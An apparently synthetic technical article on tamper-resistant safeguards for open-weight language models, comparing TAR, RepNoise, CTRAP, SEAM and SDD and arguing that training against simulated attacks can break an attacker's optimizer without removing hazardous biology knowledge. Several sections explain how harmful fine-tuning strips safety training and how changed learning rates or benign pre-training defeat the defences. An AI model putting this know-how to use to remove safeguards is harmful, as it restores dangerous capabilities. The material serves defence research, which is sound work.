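# Fine-tuning defences that break the attacker's optimizer instead of removing the capability

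## Background: open weights, fine-tuning and defences trained against simulated attacks

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. A safeguard has tamper resistance if it survives changes to the released weights. Several research groups have tried to achieve this by simulating attacks before release. The defender repeatedly runs a short fine-tuning attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. This method can fail if the weights come to disrupt one fine-tuning procedure while the harmful ability stays in the model. The attacker's training then breaks down or makes no progress, but the ability returns once the attacker trains with different settings.

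### Why ordinary safeguards come off

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights permanently gives up these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already released. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, which the attacker also has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that most users will lack the skill or the motive to remove that protection, so the concern is the few who have both.

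The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service) on between 10 and 100 examples of a model complying with harmful instructions. This largely removed both models' safety training, and they also complied with harmful instructions that weren't in the examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough. Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data also weakened the refusals, though less. Size offers little protection, since Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, as cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

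Unlearning is more ambitious because it tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that a model can't give useful help even if it complies with a harmful request. To measure whether this works, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, is now the standard test for the defences discussed here. It contains more than a thousand questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most dangerous material and cover its precursors and related topics, such as virology techniques, so the test is a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since a model may know the facts and still be unable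 to combine them into a plan.

Defenders infer from a low score that a model lacks the knowledge being tested, but this is less reliable than the inference from a high score when someone is going to retrain the model. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Simple classifiers they trained to extract the answers from the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading) did only slightly better than chance. Yet when they applied the method to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr derives, and then fine-tuned it on computer-security text, its score on the security questions recovered. A partial rise in score can also be misleading. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model that climbs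 from 25% into the forties may not have regained any knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering hazardous text out of the training data. They surveyed earlier attempts at tamper resistance and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still gives several hundred steps as the most that the best tamper-resistant unlearning can withstand.

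Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, give the common explanation for why safety fine-tuning is so easy to undo. They say that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying capabilities and instead learns a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Building those capabilities took enormous amounts of text and computing, but adding or removing the wrapper takes very little of either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account based on studies of model internals, in which safety fine-tuning relies on small, localized structures and leaves the model's deeper organization unchanged.

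With enough data and steps, an attacker can teach a model almost anything, including what it never knew. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore sets defences the modest aim of making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The natural measure is recovery time, the number of updates a stated attack needs to bring the loss or accuracy to a stated threshold. The attack must be stated because an attacker can choose among many ways of fine-tuning.

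### How fine-tuning works

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, using a loss called cross-entropy. This loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope describes how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way downhill and repeats:

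$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient, estimated from a small batch of text, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. A very small learning rate hardly changes the model in a thousand steps, while a very large one makes each step overshoot, so the loss can rise. A schedule is a rule for changing the learning rate during the run. Warmup is a schedule that starts with a very small learning rate and raises it over the first steps, often a few dozen or a hundred.

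The usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) for fine-tuning language models is Adam or its variant AdamW, rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first average by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign therefore moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether those gradients are large or tiny. The running averages are called the optimizer state. Early in a run, these averages include only a few gradients, which is one reason for using warmup.

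Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes fewer computing resources than full-parameter fine-tuning, which changes every weight. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen one, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature, which is how fast that slope changes as the weights move. For a model with eight billion weights, the full Hessian would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody writes it out, but the behaviour of gradient descent still depends on it. Where curvature is high, the slope changes a lot over a short distance, so a learning rate that works well elsewhere will overshoot.

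### Tampering Attack Resistance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known defence trained against simulated attacks. TAR extends an idea that Henderson and colleagues had tried on much smaller models. It assumes an attacker who has the weights and can change them at will, but has a limited budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker who could pay for a large fraction of the original training run would not need the defended model, because they could train one without safeguards.

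TAR's first stage, Random Mapping, scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text. The defender assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that, when it reads hazardous text, its activations at every layer point along these vectors. At the same time, the defender trains the model on harmless text with an ordinary language-modelling loss to preserve its other capabilities. Random Mapping is an unlearning method like those above, and fine-tuning would undo it as easily if it were used alone.

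The second stage is the rehearsal. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds of it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. In each round the defender does the following:

1. From the current weights, run simulated attacks of up to 64 fine-tuning steps, mostly on hazardous text.
2. At points along the attack, measure how uncertain the attacked model is about the next token in other hazardous text, and compute the gradient that would make it more uncertain.
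3. Compute a second gradient that keeps the unattacked model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.
4. Throw the attacked model away and apply both gradients to the weights from which the attack began.

Only those starting weights ever reach the public. In symbols, the defender looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}}\big[ L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}} \, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

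where $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the attacks in the training set, and the two $\lambda$ are weightings. The first term is the outer objective, the quantity that the defender optimizes on the model after the simulated attack. The second protects general ability.

For hazardous knowledge, $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the negative of the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ over all possible next tokens, is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. Henderson and colleagues had instead pushed up the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, but later steps brought it back down. With entropy as the target, the attacked model's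 predictions were uncertain throughout the 64-step run. Mazeika (2024), one of TAR's designers, said in the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the aim was to "just make it uncertain after the adversary's inner loop".

TAR approximates the gradient in step 2. Changing the starting weights also changes the path that the attack takes from them, and an exact calculation would have to track that effect through every simulated step, using the Hessian each time. This would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement added to the starting weights, so it uses the gradient at the attacked weights, unchanged, as the gradient for the starting weights.

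The simulated attacks were also fairly similar. The six for biology all used AdamW with no warmup, a batch size of 64 and full-parameter fine-tuning, and differed only in the text and the learning rate, which took one of two values, the larger double the smaller. Tamirisa and colleagues tested against a wider set of 26 attacks, each 500 steps long, which included other optimizers, schedules, learning rates and batch sizes, and LoRA. They also trained versions of the model without one of the two stages. The table gives the results in per cent. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, excluding the subjects closest to hazardous biology.

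| Model | General knowledge before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack, average of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR, both stages | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Random Mapping accounts for the low score before an attack, and the rehearsal accounts for nearly all of the resistance afterwards. The defence also lowers the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. An average over 26 attacks can hide a few that succeed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the test set-up could make the defence much less effective.

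In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed RepNoise, which resembles TAR's first stage. RepNoise pushes the activations from harmful text towards random noise at every layer, while making the model worse at predicting such text and preserving its performance on harmless text. Its loss contains no simulated attack, and its main tests cover harmful answers and toxic language rather than hazardous knowledge.

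In the third row of the table, the model without Random Mapping answered 47.3% of the biology questions correctly before the attacks and an average of 35.5% after them, even though most of the attacks trained it on biology text. Part of the 47.3% may have been skill at guessing, but further training in the subject still lowered the score. Missing knowledge does not explain the drop, since a model that only lacked the knowledge should have improved or stayed where it was. The full TAR model starts near chance, so we can't tell from its scores alone whether the same thing is happening there.

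## Three reasons a fine-tuning attack can fail

A defended model's WMDP-Bio score could stay low after an attack, as happened with TAR, for three reasons. The ability may be absent, so the attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning. The ability may be present but the optimizer fails to bring it back, because training diverges (the loss grows and the model breaks down) or stalls (the updates are too small or too badly directed to make progress). Or the attack may have ruined the whole model, because the defender trained it to lose its general usefulness when fine-tuned on harmful data. In all three cases, the biology score after a fixed number of steps can be near 25%.

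The difference matters to the attacker because rebuilding an absent ability takes data and computing, while a failed optimizer may need only a new setting. Adding a general test such as MMLU to the table is of limited help, since a run that diverges by accident also wrecks general knowledge and so resembles deliberate collapse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides separate evidence that some defended models keep the ability. It reports harmful answers, obtained without any fine-tuning, from models defended with SEAM (described below) and from models defended with a version of TAR that protects refusals.

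### Recovery time and the attacks it covers

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time for a stated attack $A$. The statement has to fix which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for the step size and any random sampling of the data. The recovery time is then

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{\, t : \mathbb{E}_A[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\}$$

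where $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates, $L$ the loss on the attacker's data and $\epsilon$ the threshold. Here $\inf$ picks out the smallest $t$ that qualifies, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ averages over the randomness of the attack. If the loss never reaches the threshold, the recovery time is infinite.

A defender would like to guarantee a minimum. Rosati and colleagues call such a guarantee a certificate: a number $B$, calculated from some property of the released weights, that the recovery time cannot fall below. If it covers one attack only, it is attack-relative. A robust certificate covers a whole family $\mathcal{F}$ of attacks, and must satisfy

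$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

so the fastest attack in the family sets the limit. Suppose three attacks need 900, 600 and 40 updates. Their average is 513, but no robust bound for this family can exceed 40. The same goes for TAR's average over 26 attacks.

The same paper contains a case in which changing the learning rate exactly cancels a slowdown. The model is reduced to a single trainable weight $a$, and its output is $z = s\,a\,x$, where $x$ is a fixed input and $s$ a fixed scale. Gradient descent changes $a$ by $-\eta\, s\, x\, L'(z)$. The output depends on the product $sa$, which changes by $-\eta\, s^2 x\, L'(z)$. With $s = 1/10$, the attacker's effective learning rate is a hundredth of what it would be at $s = 1$, so the attack looks hopeless at an ordinary learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by 100 restores every update of the original run.

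This pattern is called optimizer-specific resistance. A model has it if recovery is slow under the attacks its developer simulated but fast under a nearby attack that uses a similar amount of compute. A nearby attack keeps the same data and goal but changes the learning rate, schedule or optimizer. Its compute has to include the search for the right setting. An attacker who tries ten learning rates for 300 updates each has used 3,000 updates, even if only one of the runs was needed. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates themselves, and require anyone who certifies how much compute an attack needs to specify separately what the attacker uses to prepare the weights.

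Saying that an attack takes "long" also requires a comparison. For capability removal, the natural comparison is with a similar model that never learned the material. If the ability is really gone, the defended model should take about as long to learn it, whatever the training procedure. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) makes a similar comparison for one narrow attack, in which the attacker uses gradient descent to train only a linear layer on top of the model's fixed features. The defence has to make this harder than training the same layer directly on the raw input. This standard covers only that attack, so a model could meet it and still fail against an attacker who trains the features too.

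### Self-destruction as a strategy

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set the comparison lower still, at a model with random weights. Their aim is to make harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an attacker would rather start from scratch. For an attacker with $n$ examples, they measure the advantage that the released weights $\theta$ give over random weights $\theta_r$:

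$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $D_n$ is the attacker's data, $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure and $M$ is performance on the harmful task. The defence succeeds if the difference is zero or less. A second measure, for attackers with plenty of data, compares the compute needed to reach a given performance. On either measure, a collapsed model counts as a success for the defence, because starting from its weights gives the attacker no advantage. The maximum over procedures means a defence gets no credit for defeating only one badly chosen learning rate.

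In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues tried to prevent BERT-tiny, a very small language model, from learning to identify people's gender from short biographies while keeping its ability to identify their professions. The attacker then got 50 trials with different learning rates, batch sizes, run lengths and frozen layers. The best of these did about as well as the best trials that started from random weights, even though the defender had simulated only 16 steps and the attacker could take up to 1,000. The experiment didn't measure whether harmful fine-tuning also damaged the model's other abilities, so "self-destructing" here means that the attacker lost a head start, not that the model was observed to collapse generally.

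Later defences aim at general collapse directly. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing selected knowledge is futile while the model remains a fast learner. In their tests, a Llama 2 model defended with RepNoise resisted harmful fine-tuning at first and had caught up with the undefended model after about 400 steps. CTRAP therefore trains the model so that one simulated harmful step would push it towards repeating a single word, "error", whatever the input:

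$$\min_\theta \; L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\mathrm{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and helpful. The second is low if the model, after a harmful step of size $\alpha$, predicts the fixed word on ordinary dialogue. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, a CTRAP-defended Gemma 2 model gave harmful answers to 11.3% of test prompts, compared with 65.5% for the undefended model. The defended model's rate was still rising, up from 2.5% with 300 examples. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and choose the learning rate themselves, whereas an attacker who has the weights can choose a different one.

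SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, works on the gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_u$ the gradient on useful data, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. A small attack step $-\eta g_h$ changes the useful loss by approximately

$$-\eta \, g_h \cdot g_u = -\eta \, \lVert g_h \rVert \lVert g_u \rVert \cos\varphi$$

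SEAM trains the weights so that $\cos\varphi$ becomes negative, which means every step towards harmful answers raises the loss on useful text. Another term in the training loss raises the loss on harmful answers before the model is released, so the attacker needs more steps and the damage accumulates.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses no gradient trick and simply fine-tunes the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated subject, such as a sentence about J.K. Rowling. An attacker who trains the model on harmful answers must make those fluent answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues expect this to lower the model's general quality. After malicious fine-tuning, the MMLU score of a defended Llama 2 chat model fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 49.1%. The theory is weaker than this result, because the paper's theorem shows that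 general accuracy can fall under some conditions in a simplified linear model, but not that SDD creates those conditions. Nothing in the method forces answers to harmless questions to get worse when answers to harmful ones change.

### Coupling or numerical divergence

A collapse can have two causes. The harmful and useful abilities may be coupled, so that progress on one damages the other, or the attacker's steps may overshoot and diverge because the curvature around the released weights is high. Lowering the learning rate distinguishes the two. On a smooth loss, a small enough gradient step always lowers the loss it descends, so divergence disappears as the learning rate shrinks. The effect of coupling remains because it depends on the direction of the step. The useful loss rises in both cases, but the attacker's own loss falls under coupling and rises under divergence.

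Wang and colleagues ran the gentler attacks. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a crude measure of how far a run can move the weights. The table sorts some of their Llama 2 results by that product. Harmfulness is the average score from a classifier, and capability is the average score on four general tests. The defended model's capability was about 51% before the attack.

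| Learning rate | Steps | Product | Harmfulness (%) | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 250 | 0.0125 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| 0.0002 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 25.7 |

The damage closely tracks the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and hardly depends on the size of the individual steps. A learning rate 200 times smaller led to the same collapse once the run was 200 times longer. This is good evidence that SEAM's collapse on Llama 2 is more than numerical divergence.

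It is weaker evidence that the abilities are inseparable. They coexist in the undefended model, so weights with both exist, and a defence can only make them hard to reach from the released ones. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, an attacker can still lower both losses by scaling each gradient to length one and stepping against their sum. Both losses then fall at a rate proportional to $1 + \cos\varphi$. With $\cos\varphi = -0.9$, the harmful loss initially falls a tenth as fast as it would if the attacker stepped against the harmful gradient alone, but the useful loss falls too. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that included a useful-data term in its loss. At the heaviest weighting they tried, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and capability from 42.7% to 44.6%. The defence held, though both numbers moved in the attacker's favour, and the paper leaves attacks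 built to preserve capability to future work.

Their attempt to repair a collapsed model matters less, because an attacker still has the released file and can start again from it with other settings. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples raised the collapsed model's capability from 24.5% to 25.8% at best.

It is less clear whether CTRAP depends on the attacker's step size. Yi and colleagues varied the step size $\alpha$ that the defender simulates, while keeping the attack fixed. The rate of harmful answers was 2.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 12.2% at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 10.5% at $\alpha = 1$. They suggest that a badly sized step fails to imitate a real attack. If so, the defence might also be sensitive to the attacker's step size, but this experiment did not test that.

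### Hard cases

Consider a defence that makes every attack take three times as many updates. It is not optimizer-specific, since no change of setting gets round it and the robust bound also triples. It has not removed the ability either, if a model that never learned the material would take 100 times as long. Whether the defence is worth having depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 500 updates, an attack that used to need 200 now needs 600 and fails, while one that used to need 100 now needs 300 and still succeeds. BECON, the defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), seems to be of this broad type. It reduced the effect of harmful fine-tuning at several learning rates and run lengths, and the paper describes it as slowing such training rather than preventing it. That falls short of what *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls strong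 resistance, which has to hold against an unlimited number of training steps.

A defence that fails only at a learning rate no practitioner would use is harder to judge. Practitioners use the usual rates because they work on ordinary models, and the defender has changed the model, so the need for an unusual rate is not enough to call the defence a success. If the required rate is unusually high, as in the example with $s = 1/10$, recovery takes no more compute than before and the resistance is plainly optimizer-specific. An attacker could find the rate with a few trial runs, each at ten times the previous rate. If the required rate is unusually low, the run may need proportionally more updates. An attack that uses a rate 1,000 times smaller and needs 1,000 times as many steps no longer takes a similar amount of compute, so whether the defence succeeds again depends on the attacker's compute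 budget.

The remaining case is an ability that returns only as general capability is lost. The definition of recovery time has to change here, because the loss on harmful data can reach its threshold in a model that is no use to anyone. Rosati and colleagues allow for this by counting only attacks that keep the loss of usefulness within a fixed tolerance. With $U$ for general capability and $\kappa$ for the lowest level the attacker would accept, this becomes

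$$\tau^{\epsilon,\kappa}(\theta; A) = \inf\{\, t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon \ \text{and} \ U(\theta_t) \ge \kappa \,\}$$

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested longer training and reports one case where the model kept most of its capability and one where it lost much of it. Harmfulness and capability were both scored from 0 to 1. On Zephyr-7B with CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The intended collapse did not happen, since the attacker gets most of what they wanted and loses only an eighth of the model's general ability. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, a defence that trains refusals to withstand small changes in the weights, harmfulness ended at 0.241 and capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-choice tests. That final model is nearly useless, but harmfulness had peaked earlier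 at 0.363, and an attacker can stop training at any point.

Between such extremes, whether an attack succeeded depends on the capability floor $\kappa$. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its capability stays above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 met that standard, but two runs on defended Llama 3 models did. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 12.6% harmfulness with 35.5% capability, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 17.5% with 40.4%. If the floor were 40%, only the smaller model would count as compromised. The undefended versions reached about 78% harmfulness in the same attacks, so SEAM still prevented most of the harm in the runs that count as failures.

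A single low-resource attack that restores the ability and leaves the model useful is enough to refute a robust bound. But failed attacks alone cannot establish one, however many there are, because the family of possible attacks is much larger than any test set.

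## How training against a simulated attack can make fine-tuning diverge or stall

TAR and similar defences train a model so that a short fine-tuning attack on it fails, and they leave open how it fails. The case for expecting such training to produce optimizer-specific resistance, instead of capability removal, has three premises:

1. The outer objective scores only the model that the simulated attack produces, so it contains no information about why the attack failed.
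2. A run that diverged or stalled can score as well as a run that failed because the model lacked the knowledge.
3. The defender's training can reach weights around which the loss is too steep, too flat or too badly scaled for the simulated attack.

If all three premises hold, the outer objective does not favour removing the capability over breaking the attacker's optimizer. Each premise is open to an objection, and because the argument is about what the training rewards, it is not enough by itself to establish that any particular defence went wrong.

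### What the defender's training rewards

TAR does look at the unattacked model as well, through its retain loss. For harmless text $x$ this is

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[ L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2 \big]$$

where $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $h_\theta(x)$ the model's activations and $\theta_0$ the weights before this stage of training. The second term matters in practice. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues found that leaving it out lowered the general knowledge score from 54.9% to 49.6%. But both terms describe what the model computes at one setting of the weights. Neither measures how fast that computation changes when the weights move.

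Neither term prevents a rescaling that preserves the model's function. The attention layers of a language model compare tokens by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. If the defender multiplies the weights that produce the queries by 10 and divides the weights that produce the keys by 10, every comparison stays the same, and so do the outputs, the activations and the retain loss. But gradient descent now moves the two sets of weights at very different speeds. The retain loss therefore preserves the model's behaviour but barely constrains how steeply the loss changes as the weights move.

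Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether harmless fine-tuning still worked by training the defended model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP-Bio score stayed at 24.0%. This shows that the model does not break under all training. But the test used a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the lower of the two rates in the simulated biology attacks, so a model whose loss is merely too steep for the attacker's rate would also pass.

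Whether a broken run scores well depends on the outer loss. TAR uses entropy, which keeps some kinds of breakdown from scoring well. A model that always predicts the same word with near certainty has an entropy close to zero, so it scores badly even though its cross-entropy is huge. A brief explosion in the first few steps isn't enough to score well either, because TAR measures the whole run.

Other breakdowns would get the best possible score under TAR's objective. If a model's final layer outputs only zeros, every token gets the same probability and the entropy reaches its maximum of 11.76. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) saw a related failure in small networks trained with Adam at too high a learning rate. Some layers or blocks often had zero output, the gradients vanished and the network stopped learning. Kalra and Barkeshli did not study defended models,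 so this shows only that Adam can fail in roughly the way that TAR's objective would reward.

Removal alone, however, scores badly on TAR's objective. A model that knows English but no biology can still predict many of the words in a biology paper, such as the "of" in "in the presence of", so its average entropy is far below the maximum. To stay near the maximum after 64 steps of training on biology text, the attacked model must also be bad at predicting the ordinary words in that text, which a lack of biology knowledge can't cause. So for hazardous knowledge, TAR's objective pushes towards some kind of disruption even if the knowledge is already gone.

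There is a better objection to the idea that TAR's training would find steep weights. Take a simulated attack of a single step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. The exact gradient of the outer loss with respect to the starting weights is

$$(I - \eta H)\, \nabla L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\theta')$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at $\theta$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. TAR's shortcut treats the attack as a fixed displacement, which deletes $\eta H$, the term that tells the defender how the curvature affects the attack. Without it, one might expect TAR never to make the loss steeper on purpose.

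A very small model shows that the push can survive the shortcut. Let the output be $s\,a$, let the attacker's target be 1, and release the model with $a = 0$. This is the one-weight model from the previous section with a fixed input of 1, except that the defender can now adjust the scale $s$. The attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(sa-1)^2$. One attack step moves $a$ to $\eta s$ and leaves $s$ where it was, so the output becomes $\eta s^2$. The defender wants the attacker's error to be large, as in Henderson and colleagues' original method. The derivative of the attacked loss with respect to $s$ is then

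$$\text{exact: } 2\eta s(\eta s^2 - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{TAR's shortcut: } \eta s(\eta s^2 - 1)$$

The shortcut gives exactly half the true derivative, with the same sign. If the attack falls short of its target ($\eta s^2 < 1$), the defender lowers $s$, which flattens the loss and makes the attack fall further short. If the attack overshoots ($\eta s^2 > 1$), the defender raises $s$, which steepens the loss and makes the attack overshoot more. The starting point alone therefore determines whether this training ends in a stall or in divergence. The released model's output is zero throughout, so a loss computed only on that output would not change.

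There are also few other ways to slow gradient descent. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider three in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. A defender could release the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima seem to be rare in deep networks, and finding one takes an impractical amount of computation. A defender could also move the weights far from any good solution, but pre-trained weights already lie close to solutions for most fine-tuning tasks, and methods that tried this have failed. The remaining option is to raise the curvature, which they show a defender can do with a one-off edit that doesn't change the model's behaviour.

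### One steep direction

The calculations from here on use loss functions with only one or two weights. They illustrate why a change of settings can defeat a defence, but a real model with billions of weights may not follow them closely.

Take one weight $\theta$ with the loss $L = \tfrac12 \lambda \theta^2$. The best value of $\theta$ is 0, and the curvature is $\lambda$ everywhere. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step of gradient descent turns $\theta$ into $(1 - \eta\lambda)\theta$ and multiplies the loss by

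$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^2$$

Suppose the curvature $\lambda$ is 1 before the defence and the attacker uses a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the loss by 0.81, and ten steps bring it down to 12% of its starting value. If the defence raises the curvature to 40, the same attack multiplies the loss by $(1-4)^2 = 9$ at each step. After ten steps the loss is about 3.5 billion times its starting value, so a defender who simulated this attack would record a complete success.

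An attacker who lowers the learning rate to 0.02 multiplies the loss by $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$ at each step. Reducing $\theta$'s distance from the target to under 1% of its starting value took 44 steps on the undefended loss at the original rate, but takes only three on the defended loss at the lower rate. The defence has only moved the best rate, $1/\lambda$, from 1 to 0.025. The best rate reaches the target in one step in both cases, so the defence hasn't really helped the attacker.

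Gradient descent on this loss converges only if $\eta < 2/\lambda$, so at a curvature of 40 the limit is 0.05. Real losses are more forgiving, because their curvature changes as the weights move. Kalra and Barkeshli describe the process with a simple model, in which $x_t$ is the distance from the minimum along the steepest direction and $\lambda_t$ the curvature there:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda_t)\,x_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\alpha - \beta x_t^2)$$

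Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which the curvature would change anyway, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If the learning rate is above the limit, $x_t$ and the loss grow. Once $x_t$ is large enough, the last term reduces the curvature, and if the curvature falls below $2/\eta$ in time, training stabilises again. The run fails permanently only if the learning rate is above a second, higher limit. A defence that relies on steepness therefore has to make the loss steep enough that the attacker's learning rate exceeds this second limit by a safe margin. Otherwise, the loss in the original attack may spike and then recover.

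Simulating more kinds of attack makes this trick somewhat harder. In the one-weight example, a defender who trains against learning rates of 0.1 and 0.02 needs a curvature above 100 to make both diverge. Adding a rate of 0.001 raises the requirement to above 2,000. But a curvature high enough to make the smallest rate diverge also makes all the larger ones diverge, so adding learning rates doesn't by itself push the training towards removing the capability. It does force a successful attacker to use ever smaller rates, which helps the defender if small rates make the attack slow.

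Other additions to the simulated set target specific attacks. An early version of TAR did badly against an attacker who trained it first on harmless text and then on biology text, scoring 63.9% on WMDP-Bio afterwards. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated set, the score after the full attack fell to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks in that version of the paper fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. Training against a known weakness can therefore fix it, and here it also improved resistance to other attacks. The result also shows that the earlier resistance depended heavily on which attacks were in the training set, since the attack that defeated it only added ordinary text at the start.

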